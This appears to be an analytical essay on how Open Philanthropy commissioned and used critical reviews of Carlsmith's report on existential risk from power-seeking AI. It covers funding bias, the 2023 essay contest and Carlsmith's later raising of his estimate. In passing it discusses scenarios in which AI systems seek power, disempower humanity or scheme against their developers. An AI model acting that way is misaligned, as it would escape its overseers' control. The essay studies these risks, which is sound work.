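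Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The superforecasters in the tournament had been less worried than the specialists. This brings the total to $300,000, all for work that made AI look less dangerous or further off.

When Open Philanthropy posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schukraft wrote in the comments that it wasn't surprising the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own views. But no judge put the risk above about 50%, so an essay arguing for 90% would have challenged every one of them, just as an essay arguing for 1% would.

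A less suspicious explanation is that most entrants argued for lower risk or later AI. If 80% of the entries did, six winners picked at random would all have been on that side about 26% of the time. If only half did, the chance would be below 2%. The foundation hasn't said how many of the 135 entries took each side. At least one entry, by Marius Hobbhahn, argued that Cotra's model should lead people to expect AI sooner, and one commenter praised it.

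Yudkowsky's account of the motive is less convincing than his account of the result. He called the winning essays "we need two Stalins" critiques, after an old joke that the only safe way to criticise a dictator is to demand more of the same. But the foundation was spending heavily on the assumption that AI is dangerous, so the flattering criticism would have been that the danger was even greater and it should spend more. If Wheaton is right that deceptive AI is very unlikely, some of that money was wasted. Yudkowsky could answer that the foundation's staff cared more about looking respectable than about defending their budget, and in 2023 low estimates still sounded more respectable than high ones. Neither explanation is easy to test.

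The contest results are also weak evidence of what the judges came to believe. Under Open Philanthropy's published rules, two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts. Yet Schukraft said the winners had not, as a group, moved the judges' views "a ton". According to the announcement, the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes rewarded a crisp argument they disagreed with.

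Readers may not have noticed the warning. One reader was upset that the foundation seemed to be growing less worried just as the problem became urgent, and another feared that people would defer to the essays because the funder was well regarded. Awarding a prize promotes an essay even when the judges disagree with it. Still, the contest began after ChatGPT's release, so by Yudkowsky's rule it can't show how the foundation worked before that.

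### Agreeing on what to ask

The reviews recorded all twelve people's estimates in the same columns, and even Soares gave probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Their numbers were extremely far apart, but people can disagree about the answers while accepting that the questions are the right ones. Twelve engineers asked how likely a proposed bridge is to collapse could give twelve different answers without anyone addressing whether the city should build a tunnel instead.

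Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk, made a version of this complaint about their whole field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase the danger. The problems they listed included imprecise definitions and a failure to accommodate people with different values. They thought the most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, built moral assumptions into its analysis of risk. They also objected that researchers often dismiss the option of stopping a dangerous technology.

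Both criticisms could apply to Carlsmith's report. His definition of catastrophe refers to humanity's potential, and people disagree about what that is. None of his premises concerns whether people should build APS systems. A reviewer who wanted a ban could express this only as a forecast, by giving the premise on incentives a lower probability if they expected the ban to succeed. If they expected it to fail, they could not record their opinion in the spreadsheet.

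There are two good replies. First, the reviewers had room to write, and some used it to question the values involved. Tarsney and Aschenbrenner, for example, doubted that losing power to AI would always be a catastrophe. Second, without the shared questions that the premises provided, it would be very hard to discover that Garfinkel and Lifland disagreed mainly about alignment.

A framework can also help people who reject its author's conclusions. Kokotajlo recalled replacing the assumptions in the spreadsheet behind Cotra's forecast with his own and getting a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. Yudkowsky found this damning. He said that if the same model can give either date, people must be starting with an intuition and looking for numbers that fit it. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already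 think.

Kokotajlo was one of the foundation's most pessimistic reviewers, yet he had worked out his own timelines on its spreadsheet. His case shows that the foundation's terms didn't dictate the answer, but also how widely they were used.

### How funding can tilt a field without corrupting anyone

Philosophers of science have described how a field can drift towards its funder's view even when every researcher stays honest, which differs from the usual worry that money will change what a researcher says. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, called this drift industrial selection and illustrated it with a medical disaster.

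In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, and some thought that drugs that steadied the heartbeat would prevent them. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

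Drug companies funded the enthusiasts rather than attacking Lown's group. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and became influential. His method became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the chance of death. They may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

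Morganroth had held his views before the companies paid him, so he could truthfully say that the money hadn't changed them. Holman and Bruner argued that three conditions were enough to produce the bias: researchers disagreed about methods to begin with, the profession rewarded people who produced a lot, and the companies could choose whom to fund.

They tested the idea with a computer simulation of 20 researchers who choose between two treatments. Treatment A (which could be giving no drug) works 50% of the time, and treatment B (the drug) works 45% of the time. Each researcher repeatedly tries whichever treatment seems better and correctly updates their beliefs using their own and their colleagues' results. But their methods differ, so each researcher has their own success rate for each treatment, drawn at random from a bell curve centered on the true rate. Some honest researchers therefore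 use methods that make the drug look better than it is.

From time to time, a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer learns a method from someone already in the field, and is more likely to learn it from someone productive. If *E* is the number of trials a researcher runs in each round, the chance that newcomer *j* copies researcher *k* is

*E*ₖ / (sum of *E* over everyone except *j*)

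Industry gives extra trials to any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than 45% by more than a set margin. Funding affects what researchers believe and which treatment they try only through the results they see.

As a simplified example, suppose 20 researchers run 75 trials each, and four of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. Without industry funding, each newcomer has a 20% chance of learning such a method. If industry pays for 100 extra trials for each of the four, they run 700 of the 1,900 trials, and the chance rises to 37%. Nobody has changed their mind, but nearly twice as many of the next generation will learn these methods.

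In the simulations, industry funding made the field less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made this worse. It had no effect when everyone used the same method, because industry then had no particular researchers to favor. An independent agency that funded the most productive researchers also made the problem worse. For example, a researcher who would have run 60 trials alone might run 80 with industry's help, pass the agency's threshold of 75, and receive money from both. The agency helped only if it ignored industry-funded trials when judging applicants.

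One weakness of the model is that industry knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, built a version in which the funder has to learn this from results, and the bias still appeared. The bias was easier to produce when researchers differed more, and funding some people at random counteracted it. They noted that the selective agency in the original model would have trouble in practice, because researchers often don't disclose their funding properly.

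Applied to AI safety, the model implies that the reviews are weak evidence against bias in the field. Industrial selection only works in a community that disagrees, and the reviews show that people who thought about AI risk in 2021 disagreed enormously. The field would drift later, as the best-funded researchers hired assistants and trained students. The model also implies that funded researchers would sincerely say they had always held their views, and that dissenters would keep their jobs but have fewer successors. A new donor who rewarded people with impressive records would unintentionally strengthen the bias.

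To test this, someone would need to repeat the review exercise with people who entered the field after 2021 and see whether their estimates had bunched together. But bunching might mean that everyone had learned from the same evidence. A better comparison would be between newcomers trained on the foundation's grants and similar newcomers trained without them.

We can't tell from the model which way the field would lean. Yudkowsky thinks the money favoured people who were too relaxed about the risk. But the superforecasters put the risk far lower than most of the reviewers did, which could suggest that AI safety attracts and rewards people who are too worried. Some of that would happen without any funder, since worried people are drawn to the work. The four reviewers known to work at organisations funded by the foundation show no common lean, but four is too few to reveal one.

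Open Philanthropy also differs from a drug company. The company wanted one answer because it had a product to sell, while the foundation paid for forecasts and essays that might have changed its mind. Good intentions aren't a complete defence, since a sincere preference for one approach can skew the choice of researchers as much as a profit motive can. But the preference has to be fairly consistent to have this effect. If the staff's estimates were as scattered as the contest panel's, the biases in their choices of grantees would partly cancel out.

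AI safety is also more vulnerable because a lean in the field might last much longer. Cardiologists eventually ran a trial that showed who was right, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction, and smaller failures of AI systems settle the question only indirectly.

According to a post in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, idealised models like this one are useful as counterexamples. Holman and Bruner refuted the claim that funding can bias science only by corrupting scientists. Their result shows that honest disagreement in 2021 does not rule out a biased field, but it does not show that the field is biased.

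### The fear of losing funding

Within two weeks of the reviews' publication, Cremer (2021) wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that she and Kemp had taken their own paper through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers before it came out. They had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. She said some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper, largely for fear of offending funders. According to Cremer, these scholars told the pair in private that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism might lose the chance of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

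She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that others had thanked them privately but asked not to be named. She didn't claim that the foundation had threatened anyone, and she wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She argued that a field where people have such fears isn't free, whether or not the fears are justified.

Several funders replied quickly. MacAskill was sorry they had had to worry and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism. A grantmaker named Nick said the paper wouldn't count against them or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Another commenter agreed and added that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker in the movement, said it was also interested in funding critiques.

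These answers are reassuring, but a funder that did retaliate would have reason to say the same in public. A commenter who was about to start a job at the foundation offered evidence that was easier to check. The foundation had given steady grants to Cremer's institute, which had dozens of researchers, and it seemed inconceivable to him that one critical paper would end those grants. He could find no sign that the foundation had funded Kemp's institute since 2015, so he saw no funding there to cut off. He had also looked for years for a proven case of retaliation and hadn't found one. But an institute without a grant can still hope for one, so it still has a reason to be careful.

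One of the pair largely agreed with him. The two had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing, and this writer's own experience with the foundation's staff suggested the opposite. But the scholars influenced the jobs and funding of younger researchers, and they had acted on their belief. So the foundation might be behaving well while people lower down acted as if it weren't.

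This is the most persuasive form of the argument from fear, because it works even if the funder does nothing wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a critical paper will cost them a three-year grant. The expected loss is more than three months' salary, which could easily outweigh the gain from publishing. The calculation is the same if the true chance is zero but the researcher doesn't know it. The argument requires only that one funder be dominant, since a researcher with several possible sources of money would have much less to lose.

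A critic made a related point in a reply to *lukeprog's quick takes*, in which a member of the foundation's staff explained some of the limits on its grants. The critic said that other funders turn down most of the projects the foundation refers to them, so projects it won't fund usually get much less money, and that founders can see this and have a strong incentive to avoid those projects. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a 2023 post on the same forum, said that effective altruism's grantmakers seem to have very similar backgrounds and opinions, which would make their reactions easier to anticipate.

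Some commenters thought that a funder should be able to stop paying for bad arguments. Hardly anyone would disagree in principle, but the people judging whether an argument is bad usually hold the view under attack. Cremer and Kemp's paper was a hard case because both sides could be right. Several readers who disliked it said that it covered too much and asserted more than it argued, and one thought that this explained most of the hostility. Cremer and Kemp believed that reviewers had demanded far more proof from them than they would have for a more orthodox paper.

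The reviews of Carlsmith's report don't show whether such fears were common. The foundation had asked the reviewers for criticism, so they were helping its analyst by disagreeing with him. Cremer and Kemp were not invited, and they criticised the field's methods and the concentration of its funding rather than a number in a report.

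## What happened to the estimate and the reviews afterwards

Carlsmith's estimate later went up, his text hardly changed, and it isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy has commissioned reviews like these since 2023. He could have thanked the reviewers and changed nothing if the foundation had published the reviews only to look open, whereas if it wanted them as a check on its thinking, the objections he accepted should appear in his later numbers and text, and the foundation should have kept asking for reviews.

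### A higher number without new premises

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report, at the end of the abstract and at the start of the section on probabilities, in which he raised his estimate to above 10%. He did not give reasons in the note or update his probabilities for the six premises. The report still has the premise probabilities from April 2021, which multiply to about 5%.

Ten reviews were public when Carlsmith raised his estimate, and most of them supported lowering it. Seven put the risk below 5%, and the median of the ten was 2%. Much higher estimates from Kokotajlo and Soares brought the mean to about 16%, so the revision moved Carlsmith away from the typical reviewer and towards the mean.

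The May 2022 figure covers power-seeking AI in general, including cases where one of the premises is false. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for those cases in 2021, so a fairer 2021 figure to compare it with might be 6% or 7%.

Yudkowsky thought the foundation's staff became more worried after ChatGPT came out because worry had become respectable. But Carlsmith's estimate passed 10%, the threshold Yudkowsky had chosen, six months before ChatGPT. That timing doesn't fit his explanation, although a short note in a long report is not the control over funding or publicity that he asked about.

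### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith gave his reasons about a year later in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He wrote that he had realised "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had put 65% on APS systems arriving by 2070, so 5% overall meant that if they did arrive, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right. He didn't expect to feel that calm when facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, let alone billions of them.

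This is close to what Bensinger had told him in April 2021, in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), the post that announced the draft. Carlsmith replied that he was open to 5% being too low. He had therefore heard the main argument behind the change months before he published any reviews, from someone who was not one of the twelve reviewers.

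In a footnote to the essay explaining his higher estimate, Carlsmith thanks Kokotajlo for pointing out "some of these dynamics" years earlier, and refers readers to Kokotajlo's review. The footnote is in a passage about people who estimate the overall danger without asking how worried they would be once very capable AI existed. Carlsmith also mentions Thorstad's estimate as an example of a very low number. He doesn't credit any reviewer except Kokotajlo with changing his mind, or discuss why he raised his estimate when most of the reviewers' estimates were lower than his.

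The essay is mostly about why people's feelings lag behind their stated beliefs. Carlsmith compares this to young men who sign up for a war. They may know that the trenches will be horrible, but they don't feel it while their families are waving flags. Similarly, someone might think there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6 in his example, will be frighteningly intelligent. Beforehand, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. Then the model arrives, it frightens them, and their estimate jumps to 50%. If they had known they would react this way, their initial estimate should have been 42%.

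Carlsmith raises an objection to this himself. People with a fear of flying know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He calls it a judgement call, but generally trusts his future self, who will have seen much more. He also accepts that if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should conclude that he is too worried now.

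The argument has some force, because Carlsmith's answers implied 92% confidence, and he had apparently not looked closely at that implication. But it is harder to check than the original report, which split the danger into six premises so that readers could find the step they disagreed with. Nobody else can check how he expects to feel. He had also warned in 2021 that nearly everyone he discussed the subject with was already worried, and that this would probably bias him. An increase based partly on imagined fear is hard to distinguish from that bias.

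### What a doubling implies

The essay's rule for judging changes like this is that nobody should give more than a 1/*x* chance to their estimate later growing *x*-fold. The rule follows because a current estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, as Carlsmith also argued about the superforecasters' results. If he had started at 5% and thought there was a 60% chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone would add six percentage points to the average, so he should already have been at 6% or more.

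By this rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely to double. He asked himself whether he had seen enough worrying evidence since then, and answered "maybe". If he had instead been wrong at the start, he thought it best to say so and move on.

The rule does allow some predictable increases. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign a mile downstream. You will probably pass that point without seeing one, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, even though you still expect to live.

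Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect their risk estimate to rise in the same way as AI improves. This can explain only part of Carlsmith's increase. If he became certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and kept his other original probabilities, the product would rise only from 5% to about 8%. To get above 10%, he must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about catastrophes that the premises leave out.

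Fairly small changes to his probabilities would have been enough to bring Carlsmith's estimate above 10%. In his exchange with Soares, he had been thinking of raising his 40% for disempowerment. If he had raised it to 60%, accepted Soares's 85% on timelines and kept his other four probabilities, his total would have been 10.1%. He may have done something like this, but he doesn't mention any of the premises in the note.

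### The text after the reviews

Carlsmith published the reviews about half a year before he posted the report on arXiv in June 2022. The table compares some of the criticisms he had received by then, and his replies, with the arXiv version.

| Criticism | Carlsmith's response in 2021 | June 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel: the premise about $1 trillion of damage is ambiguous | Agreed | Same threshold of $1 trillion |
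| Soares: a system that can do that much damage can probably do far more | Had been thinking of raising his 40% for disempowerment | Still 40% |
| Soares: a hopeful version should list things that must all go right | Found the example helpful, but doubted that all were necessary | Still lists outcomes of which any one is enough |
| Aschenbrenner: losing power might not be a catastrophe | Disagreed | Still 95%, and still says he hasn't thought about it very much |
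| Bensinger: people play down the higher estimates | Might move his range of estimates from a footnote into the main text | Still in a footnote |

The footnote with the range was number 178 in April 2021 and number 181 in June 2022. The text before it had gained a net total of only three footnotes, which suggests light editing. An early commenter had complained that the report did too little to show how a failure would grow until everyone lost power, and noted that ten of the eleven ways for an AI system to gain power would work equally well for a small group of people using AI. The June 2022 version also lists eleven ways, and its estimate still excludes cases where AI puts the wrong people in power.

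Carlsmith may have had a good reason not to change the premises. The reviewers had given probabilities for the premises as worded, so if he had rewritten them, the spreadsheet would have compared answers to questions that were no longer in the report. Keeping them fixed also let the superforecasters answer nearly the same survey later in 2022. But readers who want to know which objections he accepted have to search through his blue replies in the separate review documents.

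In March 2022, two months before he changed the estimate, Carlsmith gave a talk for a student group at Harvard, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2022). He went through the report's six stages and told the audience that nearly everything in the talk was in it. When he reached instrumental convergence, which Garfinkel had found least convincing, he called it a central piece of the story, said there were questions to ask about it, and moved on. He has since conceded that this part of the report is weak.

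In March 2023 Carlsmith announced a third version, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023). He had cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025, and this left him less room to answer objections. In the conclusion, he compares advanced AI to "a second advanced species" that people do not yet understand and may not be able to control.

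Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest estimate of the twelve, was one of the three editors of the academic book that included Carlsmith's case. Editors often include chapters they disagree with, so this isn't evidence that Thorstad had come to agree with Carlsmith, but it shows that the two could still work together after a very public disagreement.

### Later views of the reviewers

In the 2023 essay, Carlsmith reported that Thorstad now considered his own earlier estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, "too generous". Thorstad had also told him he wasn't convinced that estimating AI risk at all makes good methodological sense, and Carlsmith suspected that this was the more important disagreement.

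Carlsmith's rule is very demanding for anyone with such a low estimate. Under it, Thorstad should be at least 99.99% sure that he will never see evidence that raises his estimate from 0.00002% to 0.2%, because that would be a 10,000-fold increase. Carlsmith thought many sceptics would not be that confident if they considered how they might react to much better AI systems.

But he also warned against relying too heavily on this argument. Someone asked for the probability that the next president is a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. Under the rule, this is an absurdly large change of mind, but the person never had a precise number. The same may be partly true of Thorstad's estimate, which depended on two very small probabilities that he could easily have made ten times larger.

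In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad said he leaves personal probabilities out of his academic papers because he doesn't think a paper's arguments give adequate grounds for a number, and because he expects referees would make him remove it. His 0.00002% may therefore show mainly what he was willing to write on a form that asked for a probability, and his papers are a better guide to his reasons.

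The same comments suggest that the twelve reviewers were less sceptical than academic philosophers in general. Thorstad wrote that almost all his readers have substantially less confidence than he does in many of the claims he criticises. He quoted a journal editor who had rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems. The editor thought the arguments it criticised were so poor that even publishing a critique might make them look like science. This is Thorstad's own account, and his readers are not a random sample. But people who share the editor's opinion would be unlikely to spend days reviewing Carlsmith's report.

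Aschenbrenner's views on timing moved the other way. In 2021 he gave APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070, but by 2024 he was arguing publicly that human-level AI was strikingly plausible by 2027. If he raised his answer on timelines to 90% and kept the other five answers, his total would rise from 0.5% to about 1.9%, still well below Carlsmith's original 5%. His low total in 2021 therefore came more from his confidence that people would keep control than from his doubts about how fast AI would develop. Carlsmith thanked him for comments on the 2023 essay, so the two were still discussing the subject.

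### Thorstad's complaint about follow-up

On the same forum, Thorstad questioned what happens when commissioned reviews are negative. He recalled that Open Philanthropy used to commission "quite a number of academic reviews" of its better-known reports. He wrote that not all the reviewers were enthusiastic and that the foundation did not always act on what they said.

As one of those reviewers, he is well placed to say this, but he doesn't name a report or explain what action he would have expected. It could mean correcting the text, changing the estimate or funding different projects. For Carlsmith's report, the table supports him on the text. The estimate did change, but in the opposite direction from the one Thorstad's review recommended. There is no public record of the reviews changing any of the foundation's grants.

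The foundation asked twelve people with incompatible opinions, so it couldn't follow all of their advice. Soares and Thorstad would both have had reason to complain whatever Carlsmith did. It is fairer to judge him on the points he accepted himself, such as the ambiguity of the damage premise, and he has a poor record of acting on those.

### How people cite the number

The Alignment Newsletter reported Carlsmith's estimate of 5% and Shah's own of 3% to 4%, and summarized Soares's main disagreements, three about substance and one about method. The 2023 post with an interactive model of the six premises used every reviewer's answers except Soares's.

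On the forums where the reviews appeared, at least three later posts and four comments link to Carlsmith's list of them. One post is his Harvard talk, and another is *Summary*, from October 2023, in which the writer who disclosed grants from Open Philanthropy outlines the shorter version. The comments appeared in several arguments, including one under Bates's essay and one under the announcement of a blog critical of effective altruism. People have therefore used the reviews as intended, as material for disagreement, though mostly in a community that already knew about them.

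In a December 2025 argument about the foundation's past views, the criticism was still aimed at Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, more than three years after he had raised it. The criticism also described his 80% estimate for incentives as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that this was false. The 80% is the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category than agentic AI.

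Carlsmith's way of revising the estimate probably helped keep the original 5% in use. The 5% comes with probabilities for six premises that anyone can quote, multiply and criticise, while the revised figure is only a lower limit, with no probabilities for the individual premises. The reviewers' objections also address the original probabilities, so a critic who wants to argue about a particular premise has little choice but to use them.

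### Whether the practice continued

After the twelve reviews, the foundation paid for the superforecasters' round and then ran its 2023 essay contest. It also put Bates's prize-winning argument for a lower risk on its website. These were real invitations to disagree, but unlike the commissioned reviewers, the contest entrants chose what to write about, so none of them had to work through one of the foundation's reports step by step. No staff member published a reply to each of the entrants' objections either.

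Thorstad, who had written one of the reviews, wondered in his comment whether the foundation still commissions academic reviews. The worldview investigations team kept producing research. When he left the foundation in 2025, Carlsmith listed later work on AI systems that might scheme against their developers, on how people could use AI to stage a coup, and on making deals with misaligned AI. He did not discuss outside reviews of any of this work.

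Carlsmith eventually led the team, then left to join Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He planned to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He arranged to keep publishing his own views on AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. He acknowledged that his salary, any shares in the company and his colleagues' opinions might distort his judgement. When he joined, he had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, but he didn't rule out learning things that would move him closer to his colleagues' views. Readers of any future estimate from him will have to consider his ties to an AI developer, instead of the ties to a funder that he had in 2021.
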